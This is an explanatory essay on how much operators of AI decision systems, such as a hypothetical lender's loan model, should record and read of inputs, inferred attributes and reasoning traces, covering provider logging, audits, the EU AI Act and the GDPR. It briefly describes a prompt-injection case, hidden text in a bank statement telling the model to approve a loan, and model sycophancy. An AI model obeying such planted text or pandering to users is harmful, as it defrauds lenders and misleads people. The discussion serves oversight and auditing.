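# How much operators should see of an AI system's inputs and inferences: auditability and data exposure

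## What operators can see in an AI decision system

An AI decision system is software that uses a trained model to make or recommend decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which insurance claim a human should inspect, or which patient a clinic sees first. Many of the conclusions the system draws from its input data never appear in its final answer. The organisation that runs the system can keep all the data and conclusions and let its staff read them, or it can leave much of this information unrecorded or restrict access to it. Staff who can read everything have a better chance of finding out why a decision went wrong and who should have noticed. But the organisation then holds a large store of people's private information, which thieves can steal, employees can misuse and courts can demand.

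Arguments about what operators should see easily become confused, because "seeing what the AI did" can mean half a dozen things. A hypothetical loan application shows how most of them differ.

### One loan application

A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 applications a year, about 400 each working day. A language model, an AI model that reads and writes text, prepares each decision. One applicant asks for €12,000 to replace a van.

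A loan applicant fills in a form with her income, job and rent, and uploads three months of bank statements. This is the submitted data. The system then retrieves a credit bureau's report, the lender's own lending rules, and a letter she sent two years ago asking to postpone a payment. These retrieved documents can affect the result as much as the form does, and she may not know that the system has the letter. *Input* means any data the system receives for a decision, whoever supplied it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines input data in much the same way. Its definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes data "provided to or directly acquired by" the system.

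The system then infers derived attributes, which are facts or supposed facts about a person worked out from other data. The applicant's bank statements show regular payments to a clinic and a pharmacy, so the model records "probable long-term illness". From a payment to a pram shop, it records "probably a new child, household costs likely to rise". She told the lender about neither. Derived attributes may be wrong (perhaps she pays her mother's clinic bills), and they can be more sensitive than anything on the form.

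The model may write out its working in a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In this case, it compares her income with her debts, returns to the old letter, and tries one reading of the lending rules before dropping it. The system then produces a score, a 7% estimated chance that she fails to repay. This is above the lender's 6% limit, so the system recommends a refusal. Finally, a loan officer opens the case, spends forty seconds on it and confirms the refusal. The loan officer is the reviewer, the person who checks individual decisions as part of daily work. The file should also record how long the reviewer spent, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether a person actually considered the case.

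An *inference* is anything the system concludes, including the guess about illness, the 7% and the refusal. Engineers also use the word for the act of running a model. One requirement from HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security, uses both senses, listing "inference requests" among the inputs and "inferences, responses, conclusions" among the outputs.

A *record* is the stored log of inputs, inferences, actions and times from which somebody can reconstruct the decision. How much it must contain is debatable. HITRUST asks for the exact input, its date and time, the user account, the source of the request, the exact output and the model version. The version matters because next month's model could score the same application differently. A log that met this list could still leave out how the model reached its score and the forty seconds the loan officer spent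 on the decision.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, want developers of agents (AI systems that carry out chains of actions with software tools) to also record each use of a tool, its outcome, and reasoning traces that include rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. A lender that kept such a record could find out that the old letter counted against the applicant. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, goes further, arguing that each decision should leave structured evidence that reveals tampering and that an auditor can use even when parts are missing. In Tallam's trials of the core software, reconstruction worked every time. Those trials support the design, but they did not involve a live agent, so they provide little evidence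 of how it would perform at a working lender.

### Which organisation is the operator

The *operator* is the organisation that runs an AI system, together with the staff who act for it. In the loan system, the operator is the lender, which is also the deploying organisation, meaning the one that uses AI in its own decisions. The lender probably uses a model that a separate model provider developed and serves over the internet. A cloud company may operate between them, renting out the machines and passing requests along. Each organisation operates its own service and may hold records that the others lack.

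Suppose the lender sends its applications straight to OpenAI. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain the lender's prompts, the model's responses, and the output of classifiers, which are programs that label content as suspicious or harmless. A second company may therefore hold an applicant's bank statements for a month, along with labels that the lender had no part in making. Approved customers can get zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep prompts and responses after processing them, except for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it retains so that a person can check them.

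The split is different if the lender reaches its model through AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the logs of requests and responses go only to storage in the customer's own account, and logging is off by default. Once the customer turns it on, each entry holds the full request and response, the time, the model and the caller's identity. The logs still omit calls made through certain other endpoints, the addresses at which software reaches a model. If a second development team at the lender used one of those endpoints, its calls would be missing from the logs, and the lender might not find out until it needed the records.

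Neither outside company has any reason to know what the loan officer did. The records of one refusal may therefore be split among two or three companies for a month, and afterwards only one of them, or none, may still have any. Bengio and colleagues make deployers responsible for configuring logs to suit their own use, and make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent when several agents work together across companies.

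The EU AI Act uses "operator" more broadly, to cover providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the term as an overarching category, which lets the law set common rules for all these roles and still give each its own duties. Under the Act, the lender is a deployer, the model company is a provider, and both are operators. A lender that builds its loan system on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. The narrower sense works better for asking who can read the applicant's file, since an importer may never handle it.

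### Levels of visibility

Each row of the table adds something to the row above it.

| Level | What the lender's staff can see | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | "Refused", with a date | Whether the system had the right documents |
| Inputs and outcome | Also the form, bank statements, credit report and old letter | What the system made of them |
| Derived attributes and scores | Also "probable long-term illness" and the 7% | How the guess affected the score |
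| Reasoning trace | Also the text the model wrote on the way | Whether that text matches the computation |
| Model internals | Also the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the values it computed for this case | What most of those numbers mean |

Full access means that the operator's staff can read every input and every recorded inference, including any recorded reasoning trace. Staff with full access still see little if the records are sparse.

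Operators can check more than they might expect from inputs and outcomes alone. If the lender still has the same version of the model, it can delete the clinic payments from the statements, run the case again and see whether the score changes, without having to read a trace.

The danger to applicants also rises unevenly down the table. Bank statements already reveal an illness to anyone who studies them closely, but an employee who wanted a list of sick applicants would have to work through 100,000 sets of statements. Once the system stores "probable long-term illness" as a database field, the same employee could get that list with one search.

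Bengio and colleagues distinguish auditability, whether somebody can reconstruct what an agent did, from legibility, whether people can understand it. At the bottom of the table, a lender who can see every weight and intermediate value could replay the refusal exactly and still not understand the reason for it.

### Why the reasoning may be opaque

Opaque reasoning is reasoning that the operator cannot read. It has three different causes, and fixing one does not fix the others.

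Some computation never becomes words. A language model produces each piece of text through a vast number of arithmetical steps, and the trace contains only what the model happened to write. The step from "clinic payments" to "7%" may have no sentence attached to it anywhere. No contract or log setting will recover one. The lender can test the model by varying the inputs, or ask specialists to interpret the internals, and that is about all. (Whether the sentences that do appear are truthful is a separate matter, for experiments to settle.)

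In other cases the text exists but the provider withholds it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that customers using the company's programming interface can't see its models' raw reasoning, though they pay for it by the token (a word or piece of a word). They can see the number of reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary of the reasoning. In one of OpenAI's sample responses, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning.

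Anthropic's customers similarly have no setting that returns the raw chain of thought, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. They can get a summary written by a different model, but the company's newer models return an empty field by default. Either way, customers also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which their software sends back in later exchanges so that the model can continue from it. A lender can therefore store the reasoning behind a loan refusal without being able to read it. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not help, since some of the newer models may refuse.

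Google also attaches an encrypted signature to every reasoning step, and its *Gemini thinking* warns that the readable summary beside it may be empty. Buyers have to read such manuals closely, because Google Cloud's *Thinking* refers to viewing the "full thinking process" in one passage but says in another that customers see abbreviated summaries.

Companies decide whether to withhold a model's reasoning, and they have decided differently. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI has released gpt-oss, a model that organisations can run on their own machines. It puts its raw chain of thought on a separate channel that the organisation's software can read, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the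 raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. A lender that cares enough about reasoning traces could choose such a model, though it might have to accept a less capable one.

The most mundane cause is that nobody kept the record. The lender may never have switched on logging, its developers may have saved the score but discarded the retrieved documents, or it may have bought zero data retention from the provider and stored nothing itself. This is the easiest cause to fix, but only for future decisions, since logging that starts in June can't recover the record of a refusal in March. By contrast, Anthropic's servers can still decrypt an encrypted trace, though the lender may not be able to persuade the company to show it the result.

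### Recorded, stored, readable, read

When a lender says it has "access" to its system's reasoning, it may mean that the system records the reasoning, that a copy remains after processing, that a particular employee has permission to open it, or that somebody does open it. The earlier conditions can hold without the later ones.

OpenAI's contracts vary in what the company stores and who may read it. Under zero data retention, OpenAI processes the applicant's statements but keeps them out of its abuse logs. It reserves the right to make certain models ineligible for that arrangement, in which case it has two substitutes. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, it stores the content in encrypted logs and excludes human review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, it may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules, and its staff may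 read that content. A customer who asked only whether OpenAI keeps its data would hear "yes" for both substitutes and would not learn whether staff may read the data, which is probably the difference that matters most to the applicant.

The lender's staff can access far more files than they read. Spending ten minutes on each complete file would take about 16,700 hours a year, the full-time work of roughly ten employees. The lender may well decide to pay for that. If it doesn't, and software doesn't read the files instead, most will go unopened no matter how broad the staff's permissions are.

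Storing a record of an AI system's decisions puts the data in it at risk even if nobody reviews it. A thief can steal the stored copy, a court can order its release, and an employee with permission to open it can pry. But a mistaken guess about an applicant's illness comes to light only when a person or program checks the record. A lender that stores everything and reads nothing has accepted the risk in exchange for the option of looking later. That option is valuable when an applicant complains, but much less so when the fault is one that applicants can't notice. The lender must also guard the stored records. Google's guidance on agents, as Bengio and colleagues report it, treats logs as a target for attackers in their own right, because they may contain users' inputs and details of what the agent did with its tools.

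### Safety, accountability and audit

People give three reasons for wanting to see inside a system, and the loan file serves them unequally.

*Safety* means keeping the system from doing harm, and preferably stopping any harm before it spreads. Suppose a fraudster uploads a bank statement with hidden text that instructs the model to approve the loan. A person or program has to catch this within minutes or hours, because even a perfect record can't stop loans that were paid out months before anyone reviewed it. The check hardly needs the names of honest applicants, and it may not need long-term storage.

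*Accountability* means that a particular person or organisation answers for a particular decision. The van owner complains in June about being refused a loan in March. Speed now matters little, but the lender needs her complete file: the old letter, the system's guess about illness, the model version, the loan officer's name and the forty seconds the officer spent on the decision. The lender had to keep all 100,000 files because it couldn't know in March which one it would need.

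An *audit* checks whether the system as a whole behaves as it should. An internal or external auditor might want to know whether a lender refuses applicants with clinic payments more often than others with the same income and debts. The auditor can't tell this from a single file, however complete, and needs thousands of cases, though perhaps with the names and most of the text removed. The cases must still include some marker of who is probably ill, which a careful lender would rather not have on file.

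## Arguments and legal duties on each side

People who want operators to see everything accept that operators will hold sensitive data, because an operator has to reconstruct a faulty decision to correct it. People who want operators to see less point out that loan applicants bear the risk and had no say in it. EU law gives weight to both positions and imposes duties based on each for the same loan file.

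### The argument for full access

Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems make some wrong decisions, and some of those hurt people.
2. Nobody can correct a wrong decision, or say who should answer for it, without finding out how it came about.
3. Finding out takes a record of what went in, what the system concluded and what people did next.
4. Nobody knows in advance which decisions will turn out to matter.
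5. So the operator should record every decision in full and let its staff read the records.

The second step is only partly true. Reconstructing a decision is necessary for assigning blame and repairing the system, but less so for helping one person. If the van owner complains, the lender could ask another loan officer to assess her from scratch, and she might get her loan without anybody learning why the system refused her the first time. But the fault would remain for the next applicant, and the lender couldn't tell whether the model, the loan officer or the credit bureau was to blame.

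The third step leaves open how much to record. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so rerunning the case later can't replace a record of the original output. Whether the lender also needs the reasoning trace depends on how far traces reflect what the model computed. That they do is an unsupported premise of the argument.

The fourth step seems right to me in its plain form, but the fifth goes further than the first four support. Those four establish that a record must exist and that somebody must be able to open it. A sealed file that two named employees may open after a complaint would meet both requirements. But if the file is opened only after a complaint, faults that nobody complains about will go unnoticed, so somebody has to look for them. This is a good argument for letting auditors examine many cases, but not for letting every loan officer browse them.

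Being able to read a record doesn't make anyone answerable for what it shows. For *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) checked which controls were clearly visible in 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. Records of the agent's actions were clearly visible in 37 documents, points at which a person or a rule could stop the agent in 6, ways to repair the damage in 2, and a way for an affected person to challenge the result in 1. The sample favours technically detailed documents, and organisations may have controls that they don't publish, so the counts don't measure how common such controls are in practice. But the distinction between recording an agent's actions and being able to correct them is sound. A log provides evidence for a process in which somebody can ask questions and order a correction, but a lender could have perfect logs without having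 such a process.

Shi and DiFranzo also doubt that one record can serve everyone. A complete trace may expose sensitive data, while a short summary may omit what an applicant needs to object. They would give each group its own view of the same underlying record. The van owner might need only the decision about her, the name of the organisation responsible and a way to get the decision corrected.

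### What auditors can establish with each kind of access

An auditor who can only send applications to the loan system and read its answers has *black-box access*. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. The auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible applications and has to guess which ones matter, so the audit will probably miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. The auditor also can't test the parts of the system separately, so a filter that cleans the output may hide what the model behind it is doing. And a company that knows the test cases in advance can adjust its system to pass them.

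Black-box methods are also poor at explaining decisions. Casper and colleagues cite research in which tests like rerunning the loan case without the clinic payments failed to identify what caused a result. The loan test could fail in this way because deleting the clinic payments also lowers the applicant's monthly spending, so a better score might reflect her budget rather than her health.

*White-box access* lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and the values it computes, and train it further to see what it is capable of. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor who worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently may find pandering in sample conversations, but can't use them to rule it out. If no classifier can tell the user's politics from the values the model computes, that is stronger evidence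 that the model won't pander on politics. An auditor could search the loan model's computed values for information about illness in the same way, but finding it wouldn't show that the model used it.

Casper and colleagues add *outside-the-box access*, which covers training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Auditors can use these to locate likely faults and to learn whether the developer knew about them. The paper assembles arguments and other people's findings, whereas later experiments compare how auditors perform with different access.

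Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what each form of access can prove. They start with three that show how a company built a system:

- Training data can reveal that a group is missing or badly represented. But developers can build many different models from the same data, so the auditor can't infer how this one behaves.
- The training procedure can reveal a bad design choice. Around 2017, Facebook gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts, which had the unintended effect of amplifying emotional content. An early audit might have made the company justify that choice.
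- The model's skeleton, its structure without the learned weights, shows which components handle a case and in what order. Two models with the same skeleton can still treat the same applicant differently.

Only access to the trained model gives evidence about the system that makes the decisions. Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit. Such access doesn't reveal the company's code, and the same test can work on different models. But it can't show what the developers intended, and a statistical audit may not reveal whether the system made a mistake in one particular case, such as the van owner's.

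They also set out an audit as a statistical test. Let $f$ be the loan system and $\eta$ the largest gap in approval rates that the rules allow. Applied to applicants with and without clinic payments, one of their fairness measures becomes

$$g(f) = |P(\text{approved} \mid \text{clinic payments}) - P(\text{approved} \mid \text{no clinic payments})| - \eta$$

and the system complies if $g(f) \leq 0$. Suppose the allowed gap is 2 percentage points, and the auditor finds approval rates of 70% and 75%. With 400 files in each group, the standard error of the gap (its typical random variation) is about 3.2 points. The observed gap exceeds the limit by 3 points, which could easily be chance. With 4,000 files in each group the standard error falls to about 1 point, and an excess that large would turn up by chance roughly once in 800 audits.

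An auditor who presumes that the lender complies must therefore clear it on the small sample but can find a breach on the large one, so the lender has a reason to supply as few records as it can. If the auditor instead presumes a breach, the lender has to prove that its gap is within the limit, and it will want plenty of records. Cen and Alur see the first incentive in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools but doesn't specify the starting presumption. I find this one of the more useful points in the debate because a rule about the burden of proof can change how much data an operator keeps, even if the rule doesn't cover storage.

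The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. They differ over how far to trust a favorable audit result. Cen and Alur say that black-box results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice, but they don't settle how an auditor can be sure that the company deploys the system it submitted for testing. Casper and colleagues worry that a weak audit can do harm by giving people false confidence.

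Neither paper shows that the lender's staff should read applicants' files. An auditor can test the system without exposing anyone by sending invented applications, provided that they resemble real ones closely enough, and can inspect the model's weights without seeing applicants' bank statements. For deeper audits, Casper and colleagues propose safeguards that include remote tools that keep the weights on the developer's servers, secure rooms at the developer's offices and confidentiality agreements. These mainly protect the company's models and trade secrets, so auditors who need real cases would have to add protection for the applicants.

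### Why disclosure may not produce accountability

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) challenged the view, then dominant among legal scholars, that transparency would make automated decisions accountable. It argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

Disclosing source code isn't sufficient because even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows only how the system learns, and the rule it applies to applicants comes from the data. Publishing that rule wouldn't be sufficient either, since a loan applicant could still wonder whether the lender had used it in her case or somebody had singled her out. Letting people check the decisions made about them also leaves some faults undiscovered. If an employee gets a friend's loan approved against the rules,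 the friend won't complain, and discrimination may be visible only in a comparison of many applicants.

On this view, disclosure is also unnecessary, because an operator can prove certain things about a decision without revealing the data behind it. Kroll and colleagues focus on *procedural regularity*, meaning that the operator announced a set of rules and applied them consistently in every case. One of their tools is the commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of a record, deposited early so that any later change to the record can be detected. They also note that full disclosure may be harmful or illegal when the decision depends on private data, as with an offer of credit.

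The article's phrase "neither necessary nor sufficient" is about disclosing code to outsiders. It doesn't support the argument, sometimes made with it, that operators needn't keep detailed records. The article also calls on designers to make sure that evidence exists for later oversight. A lender that recorded nothing could not prove its regularity. Even with records, that proof would not show that the lender's rule was a good one, because the lender could apply a foolish rule about clinic payments consistently to all 100,000 applicants and the proof would still succeed.

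In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) later rejected the idea that black-box software must leave the logic of important decisions inscrutable. The operator chose the system, and the 2017 article had already described fielding one that people can't interpret as itself a design decision. *Seeing without knowing*, which lists ten limits of transparency, questions the opposite assumption, that somebody who can see a system also knows how it works and can govern it. A lender could therefore be wrong to say either that nobody can understand its model or that it has the model under control because its staff can open the logs.

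### The privacy argument

The argument against full access is that each additional reader might misuse a file or lose control of it, and each stored inference is more information that could leak.

The risk of misuse grows with the number of employees who have access. As an illustration, suppose each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. With $n$ employees, the chance of at least one misuse is $1 - 0.999^n$, or about 1% for ten employees and 18% for 200. Real employees aren't identical or independent, and the lender can watch some of them more closely than others. But it's hard to think of a realistic case in which adding readers who don't need the files makes applicants safer. Adding an auditor can make them safer, because an auditor may find a fault that harms thousands of people.

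Deleting an inference protects a borrower less if the lender keeps the data behind it. If the lender deletes the label "probable long-term illness" but keeps the bank statements, a thief with a capable language model could probably produce the label again. Deleting the label still prevents a nosy employee from quickly searching for it, but most of the protection comes from deleting or sealing both the label and the statements.

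Consent also matters. The applicant sent her bank statements to get a loan, not to have someone work out whether she was ill. Her mother, whose clinic bills may be in those statements, didn't apply for anything. A leak would harm both of them, and neither gains much from the general benefits of auditing.

The privacy argument wrongly treats an unrecorded inference as harmless. If the model guesses that a loan applicant is ill and marks her down for it, she loses the loan whether or not the lender stores the guess. Not storing it protects her from a leak but also leaves her without evidence. The better remedy is to stop the system from making the inference, but someone usually has to discover the inference first.

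### Logs, oversight and explanations under the AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The loan system is therefore subject to the strictest duties the Act places on permitted systems.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates in use. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the article lists the minimum the logs must contain, including the matching input data and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit, so lenders have to work out which events are relevant. The article does not expressly require a reasoning trace.

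Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs they control. They must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the other documents that financial services law requires. A lender that is both provider and deployer still can't keep logs that only the model company controls.

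Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against trusting it too readily, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under these rules, the loan officer needs more than a button marked "confirm" but doesn't have to read every input and inference. Forty seconds may be too little time for any of this oversight.

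The lender may also lack the information to train its overseers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with staff at an Italian bank on a hiring system that uses another company's model. The company that builds such a system remains responsible for its compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. If so, the deployer will lack that information too and may struggle to oversee the system. A credit system that uses another company's model has the same chain of suppliers.

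Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation from the deployer if a decision relied on the output of most kinds of listed high-risk system, had legal or similarly significant effects on her, and, she believes, harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. To answer honestly, the lender needs to know about the old letter and the guess about illness, so a record of the score alone wouldn't be enough.

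Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for credit systems on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay the law's most consequential change. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* lists Articles 12 and 14 among the requirements with a grace period. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the logging and oversight duties, so the same delay may not cover it.

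### Minimisation and access under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the loan file. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the AI Act, shows that Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected except for two special provisions, one of them on bias testing.

Article 5 of the GDPR supports both sides of the argument. Operators must limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. They must also be able to demonstrate that they comply, which requires records. Article 25 applies the same test of need to access, so by default operators should limit both how much data they process and how many people can reach it. A possible future use is a weak reason to keep a file, and a weaker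 reason to let the whole lending department open it.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special categories of data, including data about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled that data can fall into a special category because of what they reveal indirectly, so a bank statement could qualify if it reveals something about a person's health. The case concerned the head of a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania who had refused to file a declaration of private interests. National law required such declarations to name the person's spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published much of their content online. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the Court held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive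 data.

On that reasoning, "probable long-term illness" is health data even though the lender derived it from payments. A wrong guess is covered too, because the Court said in the *Meta Platforms* case of 2023 (C-252/21) that the prohibition doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct. It remains unclear how far the prohibition extends to the raw statements. A determined reader could infer something about health or religion from almost any three months of spending, but banks would find it very hard to comply with a rule that made every bank statement special-category data. The lender's position is much worse once its system has drawn the inference.

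Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, laws that permit it and explicit consent. An operator that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. It may not use special-category data in such decisions without explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. In the *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court treated calculating a credit score as an automated decision where another company drew strongly on the score. European privacy regulators have said that a token human gesture doesn't count as human involvement, so a loan officer's confirmation of a refusal may not be enough. The forty seconds in the log could therefore become evidence against the lender, but deleting them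 would leave it unable to show that anyone reviewed the decision.

Article 15 lets the applicant obtain her personal data and meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision of this kind. The Court explained this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the check worked, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, citing trade secrets.

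The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the privacy regulator or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. A national rule that always put trade secrets first would be unlawful.

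This arrangement is more useful than a choice between disclosure and secrecy, because the applicant doesn't need to read the model's code and the company can't be the sole judge of its own secrets. But it works only if the lender has the information. An authority can't weigh a reasoning trace that the lender never kept, and if the model company withholds the trace, the lender may have nothing readable to submit.

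### Sensitive data for bias testing

A lender that wants to avoid discrimination might decide never to record illness, ethnic origin or religion. Its system may still treat people differently on these grounds, because other data can stand in for the missing facts, such as clinic payments for illness or a postcode for ethnic origin. The lender can't detect this without the information it chose not to record.

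New York's hiring law shows how missing demographic data can hamper a bias audit. According to Cen and Alur, its rules require audits to use historical data where there is enough of it, and forbid auditors to infer missing information about race or sex. If an employer never asked applicants for this information, the auditor must leave those applicants out of the comparison, so even an employer with thousands of cases may be unable to produce a meaningful result. The rules allow test data, such as invented applicants, when the historical data are insufficient, but the findings can vary greatly depending on how the test data are created.

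The lender could test the system with matched pairs of invented applications that differ only in a sign of illness. This exposes no real person's data and can reveal direct unequal treatment. But it may miss a pattern among real applicants, whose illness often goes along with irregular income, old debts and other things that the invented pairs hold constant. The lender needs real applications with markers of illness to detect such a pattern, and Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of that data.

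In the 2024 text of the AI Act, Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems process special-category data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not serve this purpose. They also had to limit reuse of the data, secure it, restrict and document access, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended, whichever came first.

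The 2026 Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and widened it. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may now use it where the processing is strictly necessary and has appropriate safeguards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the change among its eight priorities for companies. The change matters a lot for a lender that bought its credit system from another company, because under the old text only the supplier could use the permission, and the supplier might never have seen the lender's applicants.

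Even with the permission, the lender would still have to get any data it never collected. It could ask applicants, who may refuse or worry that a truthful answer will count against them, or it could infer the missing facts and accept some errors. The original bar on sharing the sensitive markers with other parties also complicates outside audits, because an auditor must either work within the lender's controlled system or send tests for its staff to run.

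### The loan file under both laws

If the lender refuses the van owner in March 2027, the AI Act's logging duties won't yet apply, but the GDPR will, and the lender will need enough of a record to answer her questions. If the refusal comes in March 2028 and the lender keeps logs for only six months, it may delete the record in September. If she complained in October, the lender could have met the AI Act's minimum but be unable to explain its decision. The lender should keep logs for longer if she can still bring a legal claim after six months, and national time limits often run to several years.

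The table gives a cautious reading of how the lender could handle each part of the file from December 2027. National banking law may require more.

| Part of the file | What to keep, and for how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, model version, score, loan officer's action and time spent | At least six months; longer for legal claims or banking rules | The reviewer on the case, complaints staff and auditors |
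| Form, credit report, lending rules and old letter | The versions used, for as long as the lender may have to justify the decision | The reviewer on the case, and complaints staff if there is a dispute |
| Bank statements | Only what bears on the decision; remove unrelated payments as early as possible | The reviewer on the case; later, only staff handling a dispute |
| "Probable long-term illness" | Prevent the system from producing it unless an Article 9 exception applies; if it affected a decision, seal it until any dispute ends, then delete it | Named staff investigating the fault or the complaint |
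| Reasoning trace | No express duty to keep it; if kept, a set period and the same care as the data it repeats | Investigators and auditors with a stated need |
| Markers for bias testing | Separate from the loan file; delete when the bias is corrected or the set period ends | A small testing team, with a log of each access |

The illness label is the hardest item. The lender probably had no right to create it, which is a reason to delete it at once, but the applicant may need it to prove why she lost the loan. Article 17 of the GDPR allows an operator to keep data it needs for legal claims, and Article 18 lets a person ask for restriction, which means the operator stores the data but largely stops using it. Sealing the label until the dispute ends protects her better than leaving it in the loan officer's database or quietly erasing it.

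Deletion also has to include copies. The old letter may survive in the trace, the trace may survive in a backup, and the model company may keep all of it in its logs for another month. If the lender deletes the bank statements but overlooks a trace containing "regular payments to a clinic, probably chronic", it still holds the most sensitive information in the file.

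## Experiments with people who review AI decisions

In experiments on apartment prices and web searches, showing people more about how a system works has often failed to help them catch its mistakes. Lawmakers who call for human oversight expect a reviewer who understands a system to catch more of them. If they are right, the loan officer should see how the model arrived at 7%, and perhaps the reasoning trace, and applicants would have more mistakes caught in return for having more people read about them.

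### Apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a statistical model's prediction. The work predates language-model systems like the lender's, and its model was a formula short enough to show in full.

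In the first experiment, the researchers split 1,250 people at random into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment and was either clear (participants saw the formula) or opaque (they saw only its answer). The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about every apartment, and the models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the test apartments. Any difference in behaviour between the four model groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

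With $b$ bathrooms and $s$ square feet, the two-fact model was

$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000\,b + 1{,}000\,s - 260{,}000$$

This formula ignores the number of bedrooms, so it overvalues a small apartment with many bathrooms. To see whether people would notice, the researchers ended the test with two unusual apartments. One, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model valued it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued at about $1.5 million.

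People who saw the clear two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so seeing the formula helped them understand the model. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the opaque eight-fact model, even though most would have done better to accept its figure. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the formula corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. On the two-bathroom apartment, people with a clear model ended further from the true price, but they didn't stay significantly closer to the model's figure. People with no model did better on that apartment than people who had one.

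The harm was fairly small. The difference between clear and opaque models on the three-bathroom apartment was about 37,000 dollars, or 2.5% of the model's price, according to a rough calculation from the published test tables. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York's prices had confused participants, and the difference was about 4.5%. The direction matters more than the size, since most people would have expected the formula to help.

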